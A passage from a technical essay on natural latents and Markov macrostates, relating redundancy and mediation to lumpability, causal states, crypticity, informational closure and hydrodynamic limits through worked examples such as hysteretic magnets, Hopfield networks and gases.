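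The same construction works for any macrostate f(Y) of any Markov chain Y. Let region 1 hold Y, and let region 2 hold a display that always shows f(Y). Both regions determine f(Y), and once we know f(Y), nothing in region 2 can vary. So f(Y) is an exact natural latent over the regions, however badly its present value predicts its future values. A macrostate that isn't lumpable can't meet the conditions in this way when the parts are successive microstates, because a single function that gives an exact natural latent at both times is conserved and therefore lumpable.

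A house with one heater, in the hall, is a rough physical example. Suppose the heater turns on when the temperature falls to 19°C and off when it rises to 21°C, and the air mixes well enough to keep every room equally warm. A thermometer in any room then gives the temperature of the house. But a house at 20°C may be warming or cooling, depending on whether the heater is on, and only the hall contains the heater.

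### A sliding chair

Anyone who knows a chair's shape can work out where the whole chair is from the position and orientation of one leg. But if the chair is sliding, its present position doesn't determine its next one. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle moving at constant velocity. Its position alone isn't Markov, because its next position depends on its last two, but its position and velocity together are Markov.

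Suppose a chair is equally likely to be sliding left at one centimetre per step, sliding right at the same speed, or standing still, whatever its position. The microstate then provides 1.58 more bits of information about the next position than the current position does. Friction can remove this extra information. A chair at rest stays where it is, and a pollen grain in water loses its velocity so quickly that, over ordinary time intervals, only its current position helps predict its next one. Shalizi and Moore accordingly list Brownian motion, the random jiggling of such grains, among their Markov processes.

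Unlike in the two-region example, the full mechanical state of each piece of the chair includes its velocity, and all the pieces slide together. Given the chair's position, two legs still share 1.58 bits of information about its velocity, so position fails the mediation condition. Position is a natural latent only over snapshots, which record where each piece is but not its velocity. Snapshots aren't Markov, so they can't serve as microstates.

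### Magnets with the same magnetisation and different futures

Hysteresis is the dependence of a material's response on its past. Shalizi and Moore write that we can treat a magnet's response, for example, as a function of either all the fields applied so far or the present field and magnetisation. The second description works for a single magnetic domain, a small area whose spins align, but can fail for a magnet with many domains.

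The Preisach model represents a magnet as a collection of domains, each pointing up or down. A domain turns up when the field rises to one threshold, turns down when it falls to a lower one, and keeps its direction in between. Mayergoyz and Korman (2021), in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling*, point out that each domain's present state accounts for its whole past, but the sum of many domains doesn't have this property. They apply the same model to unemployment, with firms that lay off workers at one interest rate and rehire at a lower one.

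Two domains are enough to show the problem. The narrow one has thresholds of 1 and −1, and the wide one has thresholds of 2 and −2. Each domain contributes 1 to the magnetisation when it points up and −1 when it points down.

| Field history | Narrow domain | Wide domain | Magnetisation now | Magnetisation if the field rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, then 1.5, then 0 | up | down | 0 | 0 |
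| −3, then 2.5, then −1.5, then 0 | down | up | 0 | 2 |

The present field and magnetisation are the same in both rows, but the next magnetisation differs. The number of heads was lumpable because all the coins followed the same rule. Here the domains have different thresholds, so the next magnetisation depends on which domains point up as well as how many.

In the full model, the missing information is a list of the field's past turning points. Each new maximum erases the smaller maxima before it and the minima that followed them. Each new minimum erases the higher minima before it and the maxima that followed them. For example, if the field starts far below zero and turns at 9, −7, 5 and −3, the magnet retains all four values. If the field then rises to 6, it erases the 5 and the −3. Mayergoyz and Korman draw the remaining turning points as the corners of a staircase that separates the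 domains pointing up from those pointing down. The present staircase and the next value of the field determine the next staircase, so the staircase is Markov whenever the field is.

Erwin Madelung described this erasure in real magnets in 1903. His rule, as restated in *Disorder-induced magnetic memory*, is that when a magnetisation curve returns to the curve it branched from, it continues as if the detour had never happened. *Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains how to recover the turning points by sweeping the field in one direction and noting where the slope of the curve changes. The sweep erases each turning point as it reveals it. The paper also cites a 1993 proof by Sethna and others that this kind of memory survives interactions between domains, as long as one domain flipping up pushes others towards flipping up.

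A large chunk of a magnet usually contains domains of every kind, so it reveals the magnetisation. But it also reveals the staircase, because the same field acted on every chunk. Suppose the two histories in the table are equally likely, and each chunk contains many narrow and many wide domains. Given the present field and magnetisation, two chunks still share 1 bit of information about which kind of domain points up. So magnetisation, like the chair's position, fails the mediation condition.

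### A glass that has the right volume but keeps changing

An ageing glass is still slowly approaching equilibrium, and its volume doesn't fully determine how it will change. *The Kovacs effect in model glasses*, by Bertin, Bouchaud and colleagues, describes experiments on the polymer polyvinyl acetate that A. J. Kovacs published in 1963. In one of them, Kovacs cooled a sample from 40°C to 10°C and later warmed it quickly to 30°C. He timed the warming so that the sample had exactly its equilibrium volume for 30°C immediately afterwards. Its volume nevertheless rose before falling back to that value.

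Granular materials behave similarly. Experimenters tapped one sample gently, one moderately and one hard until all three had the same density, and then tapped all three moderately. The gently tapped sample expanded at first, while the one tapped hard compacted faster than the one tapped moderately throughout.

Bertin and colleagues explain the effect with a one-dimensional magnet in which energy plays the role of volume. Energy depends on the average length of the domains. When the cold magnet reaches the average length that is normal at the warmer temperature, its distribution of lengths still differs from the normal one because it has too few short domains. After warming, new short domains form inside the long ones, so the energy rises before it falls.

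Every large chunk can also contain this missing information. If 20% of the domains are short, a chunk with 10,000 domains gives that percentage to within about 0.4 points. So when the sample's thermal history is uncertain, the average length fails mediation, because the chunks also share information about the shape of the length distribution.

### Refining the partition

For a finite chain whose microstates we know, we can mechanically apply Shalizi and Moore's remedy of refining the observed partition until it is Markov. We start with the observed blocks, split any block whose microstates differ in their total probability of moving to any current block, and repeat until no block needs splitting. The resulting partition is strongly lumpable.

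It is also the unique coarsest strongly lumpable refinement of the observed partition. In any other such refinement, two microstates in the same block have the same probability of moving to each block, and therefore to any union of blocks. The current blocks are initially such unions, so the first round never separates the two microstates, and the same argument applies to every later round. Michel and Siegle prove the corresponding result for exact lumpability, using probabilities of entering microstates instead of leaving them. Their algorithm can also stop early, once these probabilities differ by no more than a chosen total within each block.

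In the two-region example, we start with a block for each value of B. Microstates with N = 0 keep B the same and those with N = 1 flip it, so the first round splits both blocks by N. The four new blocks need no further splitting, so the macrostate does not depend on M.

Shalizi and Moore use the term "factor" for a variable that completes the observed one in this way. There is usually more than one choice. We could add either N or B XOR N, which is the next value of B. Similarly, someone who knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas can complete the description with either its temperature or the number of molecules. Shalizi and Moore prove that every minimal factor adds the same amount of information, which is 1 bit for B.

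The refinement may be far too detailed to be useful. Geiger notes that random transition probabilities almost never give a lumpable chain. In a chain with random transition probabilities, the procedure therefore almost surely continues until every microstate has its own block. Useful refinements require either special structure in the chain or accepting a small lumpability error.

Amorphous solids have some of this structure. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (Mungan, Clément and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated glass of 1,024 particles under slow shear at zero temperature. It groups the glass's configurations into mesostates, within which the glass deforms elastically and reversibly. When the strain passes either end of a mesostate's range, the particles rearrange abruptly and the glass enters another mesostate. The current mesostate and the end at which the strain leaves its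 range determine the next mesostate. Sequences of up to 25 such transitions lead from the original glass to 1,416 mesostates.

For spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many long-lived states, Shalizi and Moore suggest using the probabilities of these states as the macrostate. These probabilities describe a collection of samples. They can be a function of one sample's microstate only approximately, for example if the sample contains many nearly independent regions and the fraction of regions in each state approximates that state's probability.

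### What the added information costs

Let Z be the original macrostate and W its refinement. The two-line proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable gives

H(W | X^1) + H(W | X^2) ≥ H(W | Z) − I(X^1; X^2 | Z).

The left side is the sum of the refinement's redundancy errors. The right side is the information the refinement adds minus the mediation error of the original macrostate. If Z is an exact natural latent, its mediation error is zero, so the refinement's redundancy errors sum to at least the information it adds. A refinement that adds information to Z therefore cannot be exactly redundant over the same parts.

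Adding N to B gives a macrostate that is strongly lumpable but no longer redundant. Region 1 determines both bits, but region 2 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about N. Mediation still holds because B and N together determine region 1.

Adding the chair's velocity to its position adds 1.58 bits, exactly the mediation error of position alone. Every piece carries the velocity, so position and velocity together satisfy both conditions over the pieces' mechanical states, apart from effects such as sound and heat passing between them. The same is true of a spinning chair. Its legs and seat move at different velocities, but each piece turns at the same rate as the whole, so we can use the chair's shape to calculate the motion of the other pieces from the motion of one.

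Thermal motion limits how small the pieces can be. At room temperature, a carbon atom's velocity in any one direction is typically several hundred metres per second, which hides the chair's motion. The average velocity of a one-gram splinter typically differs from the chair's by only about 2 nanometres per second in each direction. The velocity of the chair's centre of mass is an average over all its pieces, so its last digits fail both conditions, as do the last digits of the exact number of heads.

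The magnet in the table behaves like the chair. Recording which kind of domain points up adds 1 bit, but the chunks already shared that bit, so the refined macrostate satisfies both redundancy and mediation. This requires every chunk to have both kinds of domain. If all the narrow domains were in one chunk and all the wide ones in another, neither chunk would show the other kind directly.

Some materials and machines store information about their past in particular places. In the simulated glass, one cycle of repeated shear involves 13 soft spots, small areas where the particles rearrange. Observing a region that contains only a few of them may not be enough to infer the states of the others. Keim and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a long train of gears with some slack between neighbours. Turning the first gear back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts leaves a separate record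 in each coupling. Single-dial combination locks work on this principle, and one pair of gears is not enough to infer the whole combination.

### Agreement without prediction

Because B is an exact natural latent over regions 1 and 2, any variable that explains everything the two regions have in common at one moment determines B. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same guarantee to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts carry over to any new theory that makes the same predictions and explains all the interaction between the parts. A later theory that adds N to explain why B flips must therefore still contain B.

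That guarantee doesn't help anyone predict B's next value. Alice and Bob could agree on B's value at every moment, but someone who knew only B's current value would predict the next one correctly half the time.

Conversely, two observers can arrive at Markov macrostates that share no information. N and M are each strongly lumpable, since the next value of each depends only on its present value. If Alice starts by observing N and Bob by observing M, neither has any reason to refine their macrostate, even though N and M share no information. If they both start with B, refinement leads both of them to B and N together.

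When an observer can't measure a missing variable, Shalizi and Moore suggest building a substitute from the history of the original observables. Alice and Bob can both remember the previous value of B, even though Bob can't see N. If each part is a region's last two states instead of its present one, the last two values of B are an exact natural latent. They are also Markov, but they are not strongly lumpable because knowing the present N would still add 0.47 bits of information about the next B.

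| Macrostate | Parts | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Chance of predicting the next B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Present states of the regions | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B and N | Present states of the regions | 1 bit | 0 | 100% |
| Last two values of B | Last two states of each region | 0 | 0 | 90% |

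## Self-contained processes and causal states

The last two values of B predict its future as well as its whole past does. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) assign two pasts to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. B therefore has four causal states, one for each combination of its last two values. A repeatedly tossed coin has only one, because past tosses don't change the odds.

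The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine. The current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. Causal states form a Markov chain even if the observations don't. If the observations are the microstates of a Markov chain, each causal state is a group of microstates with identical rows in the transition matrix.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the past and the future are independent given the causal state, so the causal state mediates exactly between them. They also prove that the causal state can be computed from any other function of the past that predicts the future equally well. It is therefore the smallest exact mediator computable from the past, but its definition does not require that the future determine it.

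### Information, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to define what it means for a macroscopic process to be self-contained. Their model is software, which runs in the same way whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. For a macrostate Z_t = f(X_t), they define three properties:

- Information closure: once we know the past of Z, the past of X adds nothing to a prediction of Z's future.
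- Causal closure: if we group the pasts of X by what they imply for Z's future, we get the same distinctions as when we group the pasts of Z in this way. Anyone who wants to steer Z can then ignore the microstate.
- Computational closure: the causal states of Z are a function of the causal states of X.

Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and information closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when Z depends only on the present microstate. This implication may fail if Z can depend on earlier microstates. For example, a macrostate that repeats the previous microstate of a Markov chain can be informationally closed without being computationally closed.

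Computational closure doesn't imply the other two. Suppose states 1 and 3 of a four-state chain each lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 each lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4} are always equally likely to come next, whatever the earlier blocks were. The sequence of blocks therefore has a single causal state, which is trivially a function of the causal states of X. But the microstate determines the next block, so information closure fails by one bit.

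The blocks in this example are weakly but not strongly lumpable. More generally, Rosas and colleagues prove that strongly lumpable groupings of the causal states of X correspond to informationally closed levels, and weakly lumpable groupings to computationally closed ones. The result for strong lumpability assumes that the causal states form an irreducible and aperiodic chain.

They apply lumpability to causal states instead of raw states because X may not be Markov, whereas its causal states always are. Existing algorithms for finding lumpable partitions therefore work on the causal states of any stationary process, if we can estimate those states. Testing raw states for lumpability can also miss an informationally closed level. If a system cycles through a, b, c and d, the blocks {a, b} and {c, d} aren't lumpable, because a moves to b in the same block while b moves to c in the other. But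 the last two block labels determine the system's position in the cycle, so the labels are informationally closed. The label sequence has four causal states, one for each position, and the partition that keeps all four separate is trivially lumpable.

### Noise and duplicates

Rosas and colleagues give another reason for using causal states, and this reason bears directly on redundancy. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is informationally closed, because nothing predicts it, including its own past. If a system consists of two copies of one process, each copy is informationally closed, so by that criterion there are two levels, though they see only one.

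The causal states remove both problems. Pure noise has a single causal state, just like a constant, and two copies of a process have the same ε-machine. This is sensible for someone who wants to count the different computations in a system. But whether a second region holds a copy is exactly what redundancy depends on. The table shows four macrostates, each read from region 1:

| Content of region 1 | Content of region 2 | Causal states | Redundancy error |
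|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fair toss at each step | Unrelated noise | 1 | 1 bit |
| Fresh fair toss at each step | Copy of region 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair bit that flips with probability 0.1 | Unrelated noise | 2 | 1 bit |
| Fair bit that flips with probability 0.1 | Copy of region 1 | 2 | 0 |

All four macrostates satisfy all three kinds of closure. The number of causal states depends only on how region 1 changes over time, and the redundancy error depends only on whether region 2 holds a copy.

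### A network that recalls letters

Two of the case studies by Rosas and colleagues show what closure does not determine in less artificial systems. One is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which every neuron is either on or off and affects all the others. Two neurons have a stronger positive connection if they take the same value in more of the stored patterns. The macrostate is the list of overlaps, which measure how closely the network's current state matches each pattern.

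Each neuron's input depends on the present state only through these overlaps, so the overlaps determine the probabilities for the whole next microstate. Microstates with the same overlaps therefore have identical rows in the transition matrix, which makes the overlaps informationally closed and means they mediate exactly between successive microstates.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, trained a Hopfield network of 20 × 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R. Each letter appeared in all eight of its rotations and reflections, which made 24 patterns. These symmetries give a hierarchy of levels. For example, one level records only the letter, and another also records whether it is mirrored. Rosas used each level's value at various times to predict its value after 250 steps. The predictions were substantially better than those for random groupings with the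 same number of values.

The closure in this test is only approximate because neurons in this version have no connection to themselves. Each neuron's input therefore differs slightly from the sum that the overlaps determine, by an amount that depends on the neuron's present state.

To check redundancy, we can divide the 400 neurons into two halves. If the network starts in a random state, its overlap with any one pattern has 5.4 bits of entropy, and 4.9 bits remain after we see one half. The overlap counts matching neurons, so it fails redundancy for the same reason the number of heads does.

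Once the network has settled on a pattern, either half of its neurons is enough to identify that pattern. Suppose each neuron independently matches the recalled pattern with probability 0.9, and any two patterns differ at 30 or more neurons in each half. The chance of identifying the wrong pattern from one half is then below one in 100,000. The recalled pattern is therefore a good natural latent over the halves, although the exact overlaps are not.

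The letter alone is at least as easy to recognise from one half as the letter with its orientation. But each half also shows the orientation, so if all eight orientations are equally likely, the halves still share about 3 bits given the letter. Moving up the hierarchy preserves closure and redundancy but loses mediation.

The same thing happens in the other case study, a random walk on a network of communities. All links within communities have the same strength, and all links between communities share a weaker one. The walker's community is informationally closed, and so is the size of that community. In Rosas and colleagues' example, two communities have 10 nodes each and three have 20 each.

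The microstate is a single position, so we take the walker's positions at two times as the parts. If the links between communities are weak enough, the community is a good natural latent over a range of lags. The community's size is then redundant too, but it doesn't mediate between the positions, because given only the size, they still share roughly 1.5 bits of information about which community of that size the walker is in.

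### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition gives another way to describe what closure leaves open. It divides the information that several parts carry about a target into redundant information, information unique to one part, and synergistic information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives a common definition of redundant information, which is the smallest amount that any one part carries about the target. If the target is a macrostate Z, this amount is

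min I(X^i; Z) = H(Z) − max H(Z | X^i) = H(Z) − e_red.

The redundancy error of a natural latent is therefore the part of the macrostate's entropy that this definition does not count as redundant. The table applies the decomposition to macrostates from earlier examples, with two parts in each case and all values in bits:

| Macrostate | Entropy | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
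| Frozen left bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of 1,000 fair coins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of heads among 1,000 fair coins | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Direction of the magnet at b = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three macrostates are strongly lumpable and so informationally closed, and the magnet's direction very nearly is. Closure is evidently compatible with any division of the information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* also describes a trade-off between synergy and redundancy. For a macrostate with a fixed entropy, this trade-off follows from the fact that the columns must add up to the total.

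The half bit of redundancy in the third row is misleading, however, because the two halves of the coins are independent and so can't carry the same half bit. The definition compares only the amounts of information, not the content. The problem disappears when the redundant information equals the macrostate's entropy, because each part then determines the macrostate.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) rewrites computational mechanics and two other theories in a common format, which requires each theory to specify its microscopic and macroscopic states, a map between them, the dynamics at both levels and a strict or approximate closure relation. None of these items refers to parts, so a theory can specify them all without settling whether its macrostates are redundant. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject from physics to sociology, says it is unclear how the three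 closures relate to novelty, another proposed definition of emergence.

### How much of a causal state the future reveals

Over time, causal states allow an exact calculation of the redundancy error. Let the two parts be the whole past of a process, including the present value, and its whole future. The past determines the causal state S, and S mediates exactly, so two terms drop out of the identity for the errors of a latent. What remains is

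H(S | future) = C − E.

Here C, the statistical complexity, is the entropy of the causal state, and E, the excess entropy, is the mutual information between past and future. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) studies the difference C − E under the name crypticity and describes it as the internal state information that remains inaccessible to an observer. In the terms used here, it is the redundancy error of the causal state. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) extends the definition to models whose hidden states aren't causal states.

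The table gives the three quantities for several processes, in bits:

| Process | C | E | Crypticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity on the 1,000-cell ring under rule 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair bit that flips with probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The bit B in the two-region example | 2 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Number of heads, with one of 1,000 coins tossed again per step | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Golden Mean Process | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
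| Even Process | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

Suppose a macrostate is Markov and no two of its values have the same transition probabilities. Its causal state is then just its present value Z_t, and the future reveals Z_t only through Z_{t+1}. At stationarity, the crypticity is therefore

H(Z_t | Z_{t+1}) = H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t),

the randomness per step, or entropy rate, that was also the redundancy error of exactly lumpable macrostates at lag one. So a strongly lumpable macrostate with distinct transition probabilities is exactly redundant between its own past and future only if each value determines the next.

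This is a special case of a formula that Mahoney and colleagues restate. If a process's causal states correspond one to one with the last R observations, its crypticity is R times its entropy rate. The bit that flips with probability 0.1 has R = 1. For B, the last two values matter, so R = 2 and the crypticity is twice as large.

The condition on transition probabilities matters too. Successive top cards in the random-to-top shuffle are independent, so their sequence has one causal state and no crypticity. Because this state is constant, it carries no information about the present card.

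A process that isn't Markov can have exact redundancy without being deterministic. Mahoney and colleagues compare the Even Process and the Golden Mean Process, which both produce random sequences of 0s and 1s. With the parameter at one half, both have two causal states, the same statistical complexity and an entropy rate of 0.67 bits.

In the Even Process, every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. The causal state is whether the length of the current run so far is even or odd. After an even length, 0 and 1 are equally likely, but after an odd length the next symbol must be 1. An observer who sees only the future can find the state by counting the 1s before the next 0. The state is therefore an exact natural latent between past and future. The next 20 symbols alone leave 0.0009 bits of uncertainty about it.

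In the Golden Mean Process, a 0 never follows another 0, and the causal state is the last symbol. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, as it is two-thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. Later symbols give no further information about the last one, so knowing the whole future still leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the causal state.

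A Markov chain with three microstates, one labelled 0 and two labelled 1, can generate the Even Process. The labels aren't lumpable, because only one of the microstates labelled 1 can lead directly to 0. The process has an exact natural latent over time, but the latent is a hidden state that the present label doesn't determine.

The crypticity also depends on including the present value only in the past. If the past and the future both include it, a Markov macrostate is always an exact natural latent between them, as in the earlier example where each microstate also stored the previous value. Mahoney and colleagues call a process k-cryptic if the future together with the last k observations determines the causal state. The Even Process is 0-cryptic and the Golden Mean Process is 1-cryptic. For some processes, no finite k is enough.

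### Do natural latents generalise causal states?

In informal notes, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that natural latents generalise causal states from past and future to any collection of parts. Gietelink Oldenziel put two joint states of the parts in the same class if, for every part, its probabilities given the remaining parts are the same in both states, and proposed the class label as a natural latent.

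With two parts, the label records what X^1 implies about X^2 and what X^2 implies about X^1. If the parts are the past and the future, the label combines the causal state with the reverse causal state, which groups futures by the probabilities they give for the past. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) reviews the machines built from each state and the bidirectional machine that combines them. The pair of states mediates exactly, but its redundancy errors are the forward and reverse crypticities. For the Golden Mean Process, both are 0.67 bits.

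The notes give a case in which the construction fails. For a generic distribution over many bits, each joint state gets its own class. The label is then a copy of the whole microstate, so we can't recover it when part of the microstate is missing.

A reply corrected another proposal in the notes, to call a natural latent noiseless if its entropy equals that of all the parts together. In the earlier example with parts (S, A) and (S, B), the natural latent S contains no noise, but it has 1 bit of entropy and the parts together have 3. One of the alternatives in the reply was to require that the latent be a deterministic function of the parts, which S is.

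Gietelink Oldenziel also described a row of buckets in which each message goes into two neighbouring buckets. He later added that Sam Eisenstat had shown the example fails the stability condition. Whether it fails depends on how much redundancy we require. If the two copies are exact, we can leave out any one bucket and still recover every message, so the full list of messages satisfies weak redundancy. But from a single bucket we can recover only the messages in it, so the list fails strong redundancy.

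By the results above, an exact natural latent between past and future determines the causal state, because it is a function of the past that mediates between them. The causal state is also a mediator, so it determines the natural latent. The natural latent and the causal state are therefore the same variable up to relabelling, and an exact natural latent exists only when the crypticity is zero. Natural latents extend the idea of a causal state to parts other than past and future, but they add a requirement that most causal states fail.

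The notes also discuss Shalizi's local causal states, which apply the same idea at each point in space. Two histories of everything that could have influenced a point belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything the point could influence. Shalizi conjectured that these states form a Markov field, in which the states around a region screen it off from the rest of the system. Gietelink Oldenziel didn't know whether anyone had settled the conjecture. If true, it would establish a form of mediation in space, but the local states of distant regions could still be independent of each other.

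## Conserved quantities, hydrodynamics and information at a distance

Most causal states aren't exact natural latents, because they can't be fully determined from the future. A conserved quantity doesn't have this problem, since its value doesn't change. Many familiar macrostates, such as the energy of an isolated gas, are conserved or nearly so.

Conservation also removes the conflict between rounding and lumpability that arose with the number of heads. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so the quantity remains strongly lumpable however coarsely we round it.

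Conservation alone doesn't guarantee that a quantity mediates between distant times or is redundant over space. For the quantity to mediate, the system must lose all other information about its earlier microstate, which in a gas happens through collisions. For it to be redundant, it must spread evenly, and each region must contain enough particles for their average to reveal its value. If an insulating wall divides a box in two, the total energy never changes, but measuring one half doesn't reveal how much energy the other contains.

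### The Telephone Theorem

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and usually little of it survives. Wentworth treats the physical world the same way. The heat of a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. Each layer acts as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes everything on one side independent of everything on the other. The layers therefore form a Markov chain M_1 → M_2 → M_3 → ..., in which M_1 is the original message.

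A later layer can't contain more information about M_1 than an earlier one. I(M_1; M_n) therefore never increases, and since it can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. The Telephone Theorem states that there are functions f_n such that f_n(M_n) mediates between M_1 and M_n, and

f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) in the limit of large n.

Quantities that stop changing carry the information that survives a long chain. If the layers are snapshots of an isolated gas at successive times, Wentworth expects these quantities to be its energy, volume and number of molecules. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, he said that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for this work for about a year and a half (johnswentworth, 2023).

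Some readers found the theorem close to a tautology. The function f_n is the probability distribution of M_1 given M_n. It mediates by construction, because M_n contains no information about M_1 beyond this distribution. The rest amounts to the fact that information must eventually level off if it can only decrease.

*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, proves the theorem formally and critiques Wentworth's research programme. Its appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary, although Wentworth had sometimes cited it as if it did. The theorem also holds for chains that lose no information, such as the 1,000-cell ring under rule 150, where the surviving summary is the whole microstate.

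The appendix also warns that the equation need not hold exactly at any finite step. Wentworth's own example shows why. Cut two pieces of string to match the length of an original, each with an independent error of typical size 1 millimetre, and discard the original. Then copy each of those strings twice in the same way, and so on. After n rounds, the average length of the 2^n strings differs from the original by an error with variance

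1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2^n = 1 − 1/2^n square millimetres.

The average therefore still gives the original length to within about 1 millimetre after any number of rounds. Successive averages get closer together but almost surely never coincide.

The average length is also strongly lumpable, since each new average is the old one plus independent noise. But it isn't redundant over space. If we group the strings by which of the first two copies they descend from, the averages of the two groups typically differ by about 2 millimetres, however many strings there are. So information can survive indefinitely in a quantity that neither half of the system determines.

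The theorem shows that some summary always mediates between the start of a chain and any later point, but it doesn't address lumpability. The function f_n summarises what the present reveals about the past, whereas lumpability concerns predictions of the future. The function can also change from step to step, while a macrostate is defined by the same function at every step.

The infinite limit excludes most of the lumpable macrostates considered so far. In a finite chain with fixed transition probabilities, the only information about the starting state that survives is which set of states the system can no longer leave, plus its phase if it cycles through that set. If we keep re-tossing coins, we eventually lose all information about their starting number of heads. The mean-field magnet eventually loses even the information about its starting direction. Wentworth agreed with his critics that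 useful abstractions occur at finite distances and that the theory needs to cover them.

### An isolated gas

The energy of a litre of gas in a rigid, insulated cube is conserved, so it is strongly lumpable and exactly redundant over time. Mediation over time is less straightforward because Newton's laws are reversible. A perfectly isolated classical gas would never lose information about its starting microstate, just like the ring under rule 150. Wentworth's argument relies on chaos amplifying tiny quantum uncertainties until they affect the motion of every molecule. Energy, volume and the number of molecules then account for nearly all the information shared by two snapshots far apart in time.

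Redundancy over space matters only if we don't already know the temperature, so Wentworth and Lorell start with an observer who is uncertain about it and measures one small chunk. A cubic millimetre of gas at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules. If the gas is monatomic, their average kinetic energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Even a cubic micrometre, with 25 million molecules, gives it to within about 0.05 degrees.

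The exact energy fails both conditions over two halves of the box, for the same reason as the exact number of heads. Given the total, the energy of one half determines that of the other. But the energies of two small chunks, each containing a thousandth of the molecules, have less than a millionth of a bit of mutual information given the total. Rounding the total energy to the precision to which it can be estimated from one chunk makes it nearly redundant without affecting its lumpability.

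### A gas behind a piston

If one wall of the container is a movable piston and the gas stays close to equilibrium, every chunk is enough to estimate the gas's temperature, pressure and number density (molecules per unit volume). The ideal gas law determines any one of these from the other two. Separated chunks are nearly independent given any two of them, so any two form an approximate natural latent over the chunks at that moment.

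The current values of these variables aren't always enough to predict their future values. Slowly compressing an insulated monatomic gas to half its volume raises its temperature from 300 to 476 kelvin, but no one can tell from the state of the gas before compression that the piston is about to move. If a motor on a timer drives the piston, someone who knows the timer's setting can predict the temperature much better than someone who knows only the state of the gas.

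We can restore lumpability by adding the timer to the macrostate, but no chunk of gas contains information about the timer. The temperature is like the bit B in the two-region example, and the timer is like the hidden bit N. Once the piston is moving, we can infer its speed from a large enough chunk of gas, because gas halfway between the fixed end and the piston moves at about half the piston's speed. We can similarly infer a sliding chair's velocity from each of its pieces.

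Which variable is redundant also depends on which chunks we compare. Suppose a freely sliding piston separates two gases in a rigid, insulated cylinder. Near equilibrium they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so chunks from both gases reveal the pressure, while only chunks from the same gas reveal its temperature. If both gases are monatomic, the pressure is

P = 2E/3V,

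where E is their total energy and V their total volume. The pressure is therefore conserved even if heat leaks through the piston and the two temperatures slowly converge. In this case, the variable that both gases record is also strongly lumpable.

### A gas with a temperature field

If the top of the box is hotter than the bottom, a single temperature no longer describes the gas. We need a temperature field T(x, t), which gives the temperature at each point x and time t. As long as the gas stays still and the differences are small, the field approximately obeys the heat equation,

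∂T/∂t = D ∂²T/∂x²,

where D measures how quickly heat spreads. The present field and the conditions at the walls determine its future without any information about individual molecules, apart from small random fluctuations.

Such a closed equation is possible because energy is conserved, so the energy in a region can change only when energy crosses its boundary. Collisions bring each small region close to its own equilibrium within about a billionth of a second, and after that the energy flow depends almost entirely on local temperatures and their gradients. Applying the same argument to mass, momentum and energy gives the equations of hydrodynamics, which provide the predictability that Riedel found missing from Wentworth's posts.

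A temperature field can predict its own future and still fail redundancy badly. Suppose we divide the box into ten horizontal layers and independently set each to 300 or 310 kelvin with equal probability. The initial field has 10 bits of entropy, but each layer reveals only its own bit, so the redundancy error is 9 bits. The field does mediate between the layers, since their molecular details are nearly independent given the temperatures.

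For air at room temperature, D is about 0.22 square centimetres per second. Without convection, the slowest-decaying temperature difference across the 10-centimetre box shrinks by a factor of e about every 46 seconds. Within minutes, every layer has nearly the same temperature. Any one layer's temperature then gives the number of layers that started hot, which has 2.7 bits of entropy, but not which layers they were.

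The original pattern remains recoverable for longer from the full microstate. A temperature difference of 10 degrees takes about 17 minutes to fall below the thermal fluctuations of a litre of gas, which are about two billionths of a degree. Until then, one could in principle estimate the original difference by running the heat equation backwards from the remaining one. The temperature field therefore stays redundant over time during this period, even though no single layer is enough to recover the whole pattern.

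### A hydrodynamic limit

Deriving hydrodynamics for real gases relies on approximations that are hard to prove. A simpler model, the symmetric exclusion process, allows a short rigorous derivation. It consists of a ring of N sites, each holding at most one particle. Each pair of neighbouring sites swaps its contents at random moments, on average once per unit of time. These swaps conserve the number of particles.

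Let ρ_x be the probability that site x is occupied. A swap replaces the contents of x with those of a neighbour, so

dρ_x/dt = ρ_{x−1} + ρ_{x+1} − 2ρ_x.

This equation is exact and doesn't involve the probabilities of pairs of sites. Now measure position as a fraction of the ring, u = x/N, and time in units of N², so that τ = t/N². If the initial density approaches a smooth profile as N grows, the equation becomes

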